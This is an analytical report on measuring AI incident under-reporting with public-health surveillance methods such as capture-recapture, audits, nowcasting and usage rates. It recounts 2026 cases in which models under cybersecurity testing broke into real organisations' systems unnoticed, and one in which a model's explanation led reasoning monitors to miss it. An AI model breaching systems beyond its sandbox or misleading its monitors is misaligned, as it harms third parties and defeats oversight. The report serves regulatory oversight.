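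The CDC considers the cost-effectiveness of active surveillance unclear. Active surveillance should be cheaper for AI than for disease, at least among frontier developers, because there are far fewer of them than doctors. But a monthly call to a developer's legal department might work no better than the Italian calls. The regulator would need to talk to the people who read the logs, and sometimes read the logs itself.

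### Estimating the total from two lists

The North Carolina study treated hospital records as a full list of cases, but capture-recapture doesn't need one. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If the share is large, the first catch must have included much of the population.

For incidents, the two catches are two lists. The version below, Chapman's formula, corrects for a bias in small samples, and researchers have used it to estimate, among other things, the *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*:

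N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a regulator has 120 incident reports from developers, a public database has 80 incidents from the same period, and 30 are on both lists. Then

N = (121 × 81) / 31 − 1 ≈ 315.

The developers' list is therefore about 38% complete (120 of 315) and the public one about 25%. Together they contain 170 different incidents, so about 145 are on neither list. Because the lists are so short, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 240 to 390.

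*Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010* (Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss, 2016) used the same approach for meningococcal disease, which can cause fatal meningitis. The city's health department had 1,300 reports, hospital discharge records had 1,525 patients, and 631 were on both lists. The estimated total was 3,142 cases, so the department had received reports of 41% of them.

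That seems alarmingly low for a disease that the city's doctors must report immediately. But the answer depended heavily on what counted as a case, as the figures for 2008 to 2010 show:

| What counted as a case | Estimated completeness |
|---|---|
| Every report and every hospital code | 52% |
| The same, without hospital records that never mentioned the disease | 62% |
| Confirmed and probable cases only | 94% |

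Arakaki and colleagues reviewed the medical charts of 45 patients who were in the hospital data but unknown to the department. None of the charts contained laboratory evidence of the disease. In 16 of them, no doctor had considered the disease, so the hospital had probably entered the wrong code. In the other 29, somebody had suspected it, and the doctors should have reported that. The department therefore heard about confirmed cases reliably but often missed suspected ones. If AI developers had to report suspected incidents, as a graded definition would require, a regulator would need to measure how complete reporting was for each grade separately.

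### Two databases that share newspapers

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same period and population, that every entry is a real incident, and that someone has correctly matched the incidents that appear on both. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, and that within each list, every incident has the same chance of being included. These assumptions will often be false for AI databases. The table varies the earlier example one change at a time, keeping the true total at 315.

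| Problem | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | 30 | 315 |
| Editors of both lists read the same newspapers | 120 | 80 | 50 | 191 |
| Staff fail to recognise 10 of the matches | 120 | 80 | 20 | 466 |
| The second list also has 20 false reports | 120 | 100 | 30 | 393 |

Shared newspapers are probably the most serious problem, because they make the lists look more complete than they are. In the second row, the regulator would think the first list had 63% of all incidents when it had 38%. A study of Legionnaires' disease in Belgium had a similar problem. The microbiologists who supplied its second list were also legally required to report cases, so the two lists probably overlapped too much. The same would happen if a regulator checked a developer's reports against a survey that the developer's own staff had filled in.

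The databases can give a misleading total even if their editors never read the same sources. If there are 100 dramatic incidents and 300 obscure ones, and each database independently finds 80% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the obscure ones, then on average each has 110 incidents and they share 67. This gives an estimated total of about 180. The estimate misses more than half of the 400 real incidents because both databases tend to find the same dramatic ones. The method also can't count incidents that nobody noticed, since they can't appear in either database.

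With three or more lists, a researcher can test whether two of them overlap more than independent lists would. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, strongly recommends at least three sources but found only one study that had used them. More elaborate models don't fully solve the problem. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five methods on simulated data, and each was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complex scenario, the methods that allowed for dependence between lists came within 20 to 30% of the true total. For AI incidents, a regulator should therefore publish a range and, if the lists share sources, describe the estimate as a probable minimum.

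### The look-backs of summer 2026

After confirming a first case of a dangerous disease, health departments often search for earlier patients whom doctors missed. A similar search followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, although no regulator organised it.

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It looked at 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. Other companies then made similar disclosures.

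| Whose models | When it happened | How it came to light | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Search of old test records | 30 July |
| OpenAI, one incident | Before 29 July | The outside testing company told OpenAI | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 19 events | 25 to 28 July | Security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| Meta, one incident | Before 5 August | Meta confirmed it | 5 August |
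| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | Found while preparing records for an outside review | 9 September |
| Google, three incidents | May | Google confirmed them after a newspaper report | 18 September |

The dates for OpenAI and the UK institute come from OpenAI (2026), and those for Meta from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the Google incidents before the company confirmed them, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google made sure the three companies knew and said that the incidents had caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

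The Google incidents became public four months after they happened, but it isn't clear how much of that time passed before Google knew about them. An outsider can't tell a company that failed to notice an incident from one that noticed and said nothing. A regulator needs to know which happened, because the first company needs better monitoring and the second needs a stronger reason to report.

#### Why nobody had noticed

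Anthropic's problem was detection. It had the records, and its staff found the three incidents within a day once they looked. The company attributes the delay partly to a lack of real-time monitoring and too little review of transcripts and network logs. Until staff looked, the incidents were like the cases in the shigellosis study that were lost before anyone took a sample.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected the OpenAI models without help, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Reports from victims are therefore valuable, but a regulator can't assume that every victim will notice an incident.

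These incidents were also hard to pick out from ordinary test activity. The tests required models to attack simulated targets, so monitoring software flagged a lot of permitted behaviour. Irregular, the company that ran the tests in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents occurred, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the incidents affected fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. They usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed.

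The UK institute found its events much sooner. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. Watching what leaves the test network avoids having to decide which of a model's many simulated attacks are real, though one case can't show which kind of monitoring is best.

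Organisations can miss cases even when they search hard for them. In August, while Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In late September Anthropic discovered the 20 visa applications, which were milder and may not have been in the transcripts it had scanned. When a search finds nothing new, that is evidence only about the records it covered and the kind of incident it was designed to find.

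The run of disclosures doesn't necessarily mean that such incidents became more common in the summer. Several happened months earlier, and people found them because they had started looking. Doctors also report more cases of a disease while it is in the news. In 1981, when toxic shock syndrome was getting heavy publicity, early reports made it look deadlier than it was, and reported cases later fell faster than actual ones.

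### An audit plan

A regulator can estimate under-reporting by combining four checks, each of which finds incidents that the others are likely to miss. An auditor should be independent of the developer and have access to its records, but the developer's staff will have to help interpret them.

#### Sample the records

An auditor could read a random sample of test runs and count the incidents the developer had not reported. This works badly when incidents are very rare. At Anthropic's rate of one affected run in 23,500, a sample of 1,000 would have a 4% chance of including one. The auditor would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

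It makes more sense to sample heavily from the records where an incident is most likely, such as runs in which a model contacted an outside system. The auditor should also read some alerts that the company dismissed and some records that its software never flagged. If the auditor read 3,000 unflagged records and found no incident, it could be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged records was below about one in 1,000. That limit would be useful for 10,000 records, but hundreds of millions of records could still contain hundreds of thousands of incidents. The auditor also needs a full inventory of the company's records. Anthropic's fourth incident was in a set that the first search had left out.

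#### Plant test cases

Health authorities check laboratories by sending them samples whose contents they already know. An auditor can do the same with an AI company by adding realistic but harmless incidents to its monitoring system, without telling the staff who handle alerts. The auditor then counts how many the software flags, how many a person investigates, and how many reach the team that decides what to report.

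Suppose 20 of 50 test cases reach that team, so the company detects about 40%. If it also found 12 real incidents during the year, the true number was probably about 30. With only 50 test cases, a plausible range is 22 to 43. The estimate will be too low if the test cases are easier to spot than real incidents.

Some test cases should include a misleading explanation from the model. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed one incident, because the model's explanation led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

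#### Ask the people affected

The auditor should use network logs to list the outside organisations that a developer's models contacted, and ask a sample of them what they noticed. The regulator could then judge how far to rely on victims' reports. If one in five affected organisations had noticed anything, ten unprompted reports from victims might represent about 50 incidents.

Suppliers can connect cases at different companies. Irregular says that its customers' later disclosures came from the same underlying issue that one of them had described on 30 July. When one developer reports a failure at an outside testing company, the regulator should immediately ask that company which other developers the failure affected.

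#### Compare the lists

The regulator can then apply capture-recapture to reports from developers, reports from affected organisations and hosts, and a public database such as the AIID. For self-driving cars, it could use the collision reports that California already collects. The regulator should keep incidents found by the audit on a separate list, because an auditor who starts from a developer's alerts will tend to find incidents the developer has already found.

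The lists need a common rule for what counts as one incident. On 6 August the OECD's monitor had two entries for the Meta incident. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) stated that the model had altered another company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) stated that no damage had occurred. Four days later, another entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combined events at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Someone matching lists by title could count the Meta incident three times. If each affected organisation counted as one incident and a separate field recorded the shared fault, the regulator could count both incidents and faults.

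The four checks could run once a year, but a serious new kind of incident should trigger a search straight away. The regulator could describe the pattern to every large developer and give each 14 days to search its records and reply, even if it found nothing. Anthropic's first search took a day, so two weeks seems realistic for a first answer. Because that search missed an incident, developers should have to state which records they searched and repeat the search more widely within a few months.

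## Turning incident counts into rates and trends

Suppose a regulator receives 50 incident reports one year and 100 the next. AI systems may be causing more harm each time somebody uses them, people may be using them more, or companies may be reporting a larger share of what goes wrong. The number of reports depends on all three:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

| | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
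|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| Second year, if harm per use doubled | 10 million | 20 | 50% | 100 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 20 million | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| Second year, if reporting doubled | 10 million | 10 | 100% | 100 |

The number of AI incidents reported in a year can double because harm per use has doubled, because people use the systems twice as much, or because twice the share of incidents is reported. The regulator should be alarmed by the first and pleased by the last. An audit can estimate the share reported. To tell the other two causes apart, the regulator has to know how much people use the systems, but first it has to make sure that the two years' counts measure the same thing.

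### When the definition changes

In January 1993 the United States widened its definition of AIDS, which had depended on certain serious illnesses. The new definition added anyone with HIV whose CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, had fallen below 200 per microlitre of blood, and anyone with HIV who had tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia or invasive cervical cancer. According to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*, reported cases rose by 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, although cases that met the old definition fell by 2%. The agency had expected a 75% rise in reported cases.

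Much of the increase was a backlog, since 56% of the cases reported in 1993 had been diagnosed in an earlier year. Reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the last, so the 1993 figures alone would have made the epidemic appear to be in rapid decline.

To recover the real trend, CDC staff estimated when each patient who qualified only by cell count would have developed an illness on the older list. The median delay was 19 months. After a further adjustment for late reports, CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* put the increase at 3%, from 60,000 cases to 62,000. This small overall increase hid a 23% rise among people infected through heterosexual contact and a 1% fall among gay and bisexual men.

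Reported Lyme disease cases jumped similarly in 2022. States with many cases had struggled to collect clinical details on each patient, so a new definition let them report cases on laboratory evidence alone. National cases were 68.5% above the 2017 to 2019 average, and cases in Massachusetts rose from 144 a year to 5,052. In *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, Kugeler, Earley and colleagues attribute the increase to the new method rather than to greater risk, and warn that the change rules out detailed comparison with earlier years.

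AI incident counts will jump in the same way if California extends SB 53 to near misses or to models in training. A regulator can prepare by recording, for at least a year, whether each report would also have qualified under the old definition, and by publishing both counts. The old-definition count will still be a little unreliable. CDC found that doctors who had reported a patient based on a cell count might not report a later illness, and a developer that has reported a near miss may likewise not report the harm that followed.

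### Reports still on the way

The most recent months always look better than they were, because some reports haven't arrived yet. Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating how many events have already happened. The simplest version divides the reports received so far by the share that has usually arrived by this point. At the end of November, a regulator might have these figures:

| Month | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated total |
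|---|---|---|---|
| September | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| October | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| November | 12 | 40% | 30 |

Incidents appear to have more than halved since September in the raw counts, but to have stayed level in the nowcast. The November estimate is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. With so few reports, that estimate has a range of roughly 19 to 45 from chance alone, even if the 40% is exactly right.

The 40% comes from past months, so the estimate is wrong when companies start reporting faster or slower. If a new deadline speeds up reporting, so that 60% of reports arrive within the month, 12 reports mean 20 incidents, and the nowcast of 30 is 50% too high. If companies slow down and only 25% arrive in time, the true number is 48. The regulator would publish 30 in both cases and discover the mistake only as later reports came in.

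New York City's health department had this difficulty in the spring of 2020. *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking* (Greene, McGough and colleagues, 2020) compared the department's nowcasts with the final counts. The nowcasts tended to be too high until mid-May and too low by the end of the month, because the delays had changed. In the version the department used at the time, the 95% intervals contained the true number on only 16% of days. Learning the delays from the last two weeks instead of three, and allowing for more random variation, raised this to 81%. Even the flawed nowcasts were useful, because they kept officials from mistaking missing reports for a decline in disease.

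A more elaborate model can let the delays change over time and by day of the week, as Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020) did in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*. But any nowcast needs the date of each event as well as the date of its report. Only 45% of the Bavarian cases had a usable date for the first symptoms, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. AI reporting forms that make the incident date optional will cause the same problem.

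AI incidents are also few, and old ones can arrive in batches. When a developer searches its logs and reports six months of incidents at once, the software overestimates the usual reporting delay and so inflates its estimate for the current month. Marking incidents found this way and leaving them out when estimating the usual delay would be safer.

### Dividing by use

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. Among AI systems, self-driving cars are the easiest to calculate a rate for, because companies already count the miles driven. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with estimates of the distance driven.

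| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |

Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per mile fell by about 42%. The mileage figure is weak because the researchers had to combine an industry association's estimates with milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. The rate would have fallen as long as the cars drove more than about 108 million miles in 2025, so we can be fairly confident that it fell, but less sure by how much.

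### Six phases for AI incidents

Early in 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database (AIID) declared that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." Four days later a Guardian headline called it a study. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, take this as a sign that the public wants such declarations and that somebody should make them more carefully. They propose sorting each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

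1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone undetected.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents are growing faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
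6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

A government might only monitor incidents during the first two phases and send investigators during the next two. An incident type can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

The method makes three adjustments before assigning a phase. A nowcast estimates the reports that have not yet arrived, a measure of exposure turns counts into rates, and a regression on Google searches removes the part of a rise that public attention could explain. Software then assigns each month to a phase based on the level of risk and its recent trend. The researchers skipped the adjustment for public attention for self-driving cars because they considered bursts of media coverage to be short.

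#### The test against California's collision reports

The researchers tried the method on 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean delay between incident and report was 170 days, but the fitted delay curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the average.

California provides an unusually good check because companies that test self-driving cars on its roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and also file the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records for the months both cover.

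| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents per month | 0 to 4 in the AIID, 0 to 22 at the DMV |
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Best correlation, allowing for late news reports | 0.199, with a lag of two months |
| Months that both records put in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.062 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, so the phases from the AIID are almost no guide to the phases in the official record. The paper counts 85 shared months between January 2019 and February 2025, but that period has only 74, so the exact percentages may need correcting.

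The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AIID. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. This phase never occurs in the DMV record, so the two could not have agreed in more than 46% of months. The AIID also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision, neither of which belongs in the DMV's figures.

Those differences can't explain the data on Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV recorded six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the suspension and almost none after it. In the AIID, incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which the researchers attributed to news coverage. A regulator who relied on the AIID could have concluded that the suspension had failed.

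Adjusted for exposure, the 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles come to 1.67 per million miles. The rate declined between late 2020 and late 2024, and the researchers conclude that more driving, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.274), and the mileage covers only California while the incidents include other places. The rate is also less than a fifth of the 9.4 per million miles that mandatory crash reports gave for 2024, so rates from different sources are comparable only if they count the same events.

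#### How much the experts added

Abraham and colleagues conclude that software alone can't determine the phase and that panels of experts must decide, using the statistics as an aid. The test supports the claim about software well, but the evidence that experts would do better is weak because the researchers didn't convene a panel.

Instead they read the record themselves, removed the Tesla incidents, and picked out three events that seemed to mark a change: Waymo's first collision in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that showed the company had begun to compete, and the October 2023 incident that ended Cruise's service. They report that two of these match important breaks in the data. The nearest breaks in the DMV series are in December 2021, six months before the Cruise crash, and August 2023, two months before the October incident.

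The researchers already knew what had happened in the industry, and anyone who had followed it would choose Cruise's withdrawal as a turning point, with or without the AIID. Abraham and colleagues write in the conference abstract that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss", but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They acknowledge in the full paper that the reading found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous the cars were.

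A fair test would be to give several panels the AIID's reports up to a certain date, withhold all later information and the DMV data, and ask each panel to name the phase. Edelstein and colleagues took similar care when they tested the WHO's four questions. If the panels' answers differed from one another as much as the software's results differed from the DMV's, expert judgement would not be much of a solution.

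#### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

No official record of deepfakes exists, and nobody knows how many are made. Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars (bookmarks that programmers give to software projects) for eight deepfake tools as a stand-in for exposure. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date. They then analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

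The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for all 43 remaining months. The paper connects this rise to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, although both appeared on GitHub only in 2023. The rise remained when the half-life and other settings were changed, which is some reassurance about the calculation. It doesn't show that stars are a good measure of use, because a star records only that a programmer liked a tool, not how many fake videos people made with it. Commercial apps are also missing from the data.

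The results for 2025 depend heavily on this choice. From February to September the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk was close to average because the number of stars had multiplied too. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use. Their six-phase rules also label the period since March 2022 "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because they found no intervention that had led to a lasting reduction in risk. The choice of label could affect whether a minister decides to act.

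### One precise question at a time

Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst write down exactly what to count. Their template, SORT, specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In their main case, the analyst considers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts how many per year involve the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

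The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

- **Tier 1:** direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports;
- **Tier 2:** a combination of partial sources;
- **Tier 3:** a range from experts;
- **Tier 4:** no estimate, when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Public incident databases supply only a minimum for the harm. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the answer, which is one of four trajectories:

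| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Use falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A simulation varies the estimates within their margins of error and gives each trajectory a weight. If a trend is too small or too uncertain, some or all of the weight goes to "unclassifiable".

#### The self-harm case

No source counts these conversations, so the researchers based their estimates mainly on OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers used the company's test results to estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to every major chatbot in the United States.

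| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of responses that were bad | 60% | 33% |

The method gave a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating". These weights aren't ordinary probabilities, because the method shifts some weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that step, the same inputs would give "Mitigating" about 82%.

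The label "mitigating" is too reassuring, because the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues warn that readers should always look at the absolute figures too. The fall in harm per use is also based entirely on OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations. The fall was smaller if other chatbots improved more slowly or if the tests made the newer models look better than they were. The trend may have been quite different on platforms built around fictional characters, which are popular with teenagers.

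A raw count would still have been far more misleading. The AIID's matching entries contained two cases of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two broad entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

#### Declining to answer

The researchers judged three of the paper's five worked cases unclassifiable. One concerns data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while the total for the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed. The other two cases concern wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and investment scams that use deepfakes.

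A regulator can use such an answer to identify the missing data. Financial authorities may already hold enough breach reports to settle the first case, and requiring police forces to disclose how often they use facial recognition might settle the second.

### The two methods compared

| | Abraham and colleagues | Mengesha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | Month by month over several years | One period against the next |
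| Main evidence on harm | The AIID | The best source available |
| Result | One of six phases | Weights for four trajectories |
| When data are missing | A month without reports counts as "no evidenced occurrence" | The analyst can abstain |
| Check against an official record | Agreement barely better than chance | None |

For a regulator starting now, the second method seems the better choice. It requires people to agree on what they are counting, and it doesn't treat a lack of reports as a finding. But nobody has tested its results against an independent record, as Abraham and colleagues did with theirs, and it would miss a surge that began and ended within a year. The six phases could become more useful for incident types with mandatory reports and monthly usage figures.

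The two papers' methods differ most clearly on deepfakes. One uses GitHub stars to find a lasting change in risk, while the other does not classify deepfake investment scams because nobody can count the attempts. The questions aren't identical, but the second approach is easier to defend. Simon Mylius, Peter Slattery and Sean McGregor worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement on points such as the need for exposure data is not independent.

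### The usage figures a regulator should require

Developers and deployers could supply much better denominators than stars or press releases. The right one depends on the incident:

| Type of incident | Exposure to report | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into outside systems | Runs in which an agent could reach outside systems, with tests listed separately | Developer |
| A chatbot gives harmful advice | Conversations on the subject, such as health or self-harm | Developer |
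| A system makes wrong or biased decisions | Decisions made, by outcome and affected group | Deployer |
| A self-driving car crashes | Miles driven without a human in control | Operator |
| Someone commits fraud with a deepfake | Images, videos and voices generated | Hosted services; nobody for downloaded tools |

Companies should file these figures monthly, by country and model version, so that a regulator can match them to incident reports. They should also state what share of their records they reviewed and when they changed their monitoring tools, because a company that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents. Anthropic's count of six affected test runs was informative only because the company also disclosed that it had searched 141,006 runs.

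The law would need to define each unit. Otherwise, a developer could halve its apparent incident rate by counting millions of trivial automated requests as uses, and a car company could do the same by driving on empty roads at night.

Companies will object that usage figures are trade secrets, because competitors could learn from them which products are growing and roughly how much they earn. This is a good reason to protect detailed figures, especially any that identify a customer, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. Self-driving companies in California already file their mileage, and the EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms publish their average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has announced its weekly user numbers.

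A regulator could collect usage figures in confidence and publish only incident rates, but anyone who knew a company's incident count could still work out its usage. For example, a company with 20 known incidents and a published rate of four per million uses must have had five million uses. Combining several companies' figures helps only if there are enough companies, since with two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

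An index would reveal less. If the 2024 crash rate for self-driving cars were set at 100, the 2025 rate would be 58, and readers could see the improvement without learning any company's mileage. They could still work out from the index and the crash counts that driving had grown about 3.3-fold. If a company could show that revealing even this growth would hurt it, the regulator could publish that company's index a year late and let an independent auditor check the current figures in the meantime.

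## Sending findings back to those who report

An index of incident rates would also help the companies that supplied the figures, since each could compare its rate with the others'. Epidemiologists consider sending findings back to contributors part of surveillance. In 1963 Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's chief epidemiologist, defined surveillance to include regularly sending the data to everyone who had contributed and everyone else who needed to know.

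One reason to send findings back is that the people who report often have to act as well. A doctor who knows that measles is in the county will suspect it sooner in the next child with a rash. Another reason is that people may stop reporting if they never hear back. *An intervention to improve notifiable disease reporting using ambulatory clinics* (Trepka, Zhang and Leguen, 2008) cites surveys in which doctors said they didn't report because they believed nobody acted on the data.

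### Four kinds of feedback

| Kind | In disease reporting | For an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | An automatic reply telling the clinic that its report has arrived | A reference number and the name of a contact |
| Answer about the case | The laboratory has confirmed measles, and staff have traced the contacts | Two other developers have reported the same fault |
| Periodic bulletin | Monthly case counts and outbreaks in the district | A regular account of new failures and how companies fixed them |
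| Visible action | The department closes a contaminated well | A testing company closes a route to the internet and tells its customers |

Software can acknowledge a report, but answering a question about the case takes someone who understands it. A bulletin also reaches people who had nothing to report. Visible action is probably the most persuasive kind of feedback, but no office can promise it for every report.

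### Does feedback increase reporting?

The evidence that feedback improves reporting is weak. The Miami-Dade County health department ran a randomised trial in 2003, with 244 clinics in the programme and 199 in a control group. Each clinic in the programme was to get a visit from a health department employee to explain the rules, then a faxed reminder every two weeks and a monthly newsletter for six months. Some clinics refused the visit or dropped out, and 190 received the whole programme. Reported cases per 100 clinics rose from 45.1 to 49.6 in the programme group and from 39.2 to 40.2 in the control group. Neither change was statistically significant, and reports didn't arrive significantly faster.

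Fewer than one in five clinics had any case to report, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Trepka and colleagues put the cost at $1,278 for each additional case, attributing to the programme all 13 extra cases that its clinics were the first to report. But first reports from the control clinics rose too. If first reports from the programme's clinics had risen only as much as those from the control clinics, they would have included about ten of the 13 anyway, and each extra case due to the programme would have cost nearly $5,000.

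Los Angeles County had tried a newsletter on a much larger scale. *Improving Disease Reporting in Los Angeles County* (Weiss, Strassburg and Fannin, 1988) describes a monthly letter sent to 23,000 health professionals from September 1979. One issue covered a hepatitis A outbreak that began with a food handler whose doctor had diagnosed the disease but not reported it, and who lost his licence for a year. A year after the first issue, the county sent every recipient ten postage-paid reporting cards. The share of doctors familiar with the card rose from 51% to 61%, but the number of reports did not rise significantly.

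Telephone calls have worked better. In Monroe County, New York, calls to private doctors increased reporting of four diseases 4.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for a weekly letter, and in a Denver trial only calls helped. But the callers were asking for cases, so these trials are mainly evidence for active surveillance. None of them tested whether a doctor who gets an answer about one patient is more likely to report the next.

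Doctors say they want feedback. Krause, Ropers and Stark (2005), in *Notifiable Disease Surveillance and Practicing Physicians*, surveyed 1,320 German primary care doctors and found that only 41% had ever received any. Most of those doctors had found it in scientific journals, and just 12% had seen a report from their state health department. Asked what they wanted to hear about, 85% of the doctors surveyed chose outbreaks and 48% chose trends. But when they were asked for the two most important conditions for joining a voluntary reporting scheme, 78% chose easy handling and 43% chose feedback. Only 15% of the doctors who received the questionnaire returned it, and they may have cared more about surveillance than most.

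### A district bulletin in Vellore and Kottayam

The most encouraging account comes from North Arcot, the district around Vellore in southern India. From the 1980s, doctors there ran a reporting system for about five million people that included every hospital, public and private. Staff checked the reports daily for clusters and responded with investigations, vaccination or treatment. In *Disease surveillance at district level*, Jacob John, Samuel and colleagues (1998) attribute the system's success partly to a monthly bulletin and to actions that reporters could see. They also credit simple procedures, personal rapport and a low budget of under $50,000 a year, less than one US cent per person.

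Kerala state tested the model in Kottayam district from 1999 to 2001. *Communicable diseases monitored by disease surveillance in Kottayam district, Kerala state, India* (Jacob John, Rajappan and Arjunan, 2004) reports that doctors sent in prepaid postcards, an official checked them every day, and every reporting centre received a free monthly bulletin. About 100 reports arrived each month, and they revealed a cholera outbreak early enough for officials to contain it.

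Neither account describes a comparison district without a bulletin, and the people who built the system also judged it. The system could have succeeded because the cards were easy to fill in, or because the staff knew the doctors personally. The effect of Sierra Leone's weekly bulletin after the Ebola epidemic is also hard to isolate. *Revitalization of integrated disease surveillance and response in Sierra Leone* credits the bulletin with more complete and timely reporting, but the bulletin showed which districts were late, and officials then contacted those districts to find out why.

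The Indian system differed from the newsletters in Miami and Los Angeles mainly in that doctors in Kottayam could see that officials had acted on the cards. *From habits of attrition to modes of inclusion* reports that a survey of private doctors in Alappuzha, another district of Kerala, likewise recommended showing them that notification helps to control disease. This suggests that an AI regulator's bulletin should describe actions taken in response to reports. A bulletin of counts alone will probably have little effect on reporting, though it may still help readers recognise a failure.

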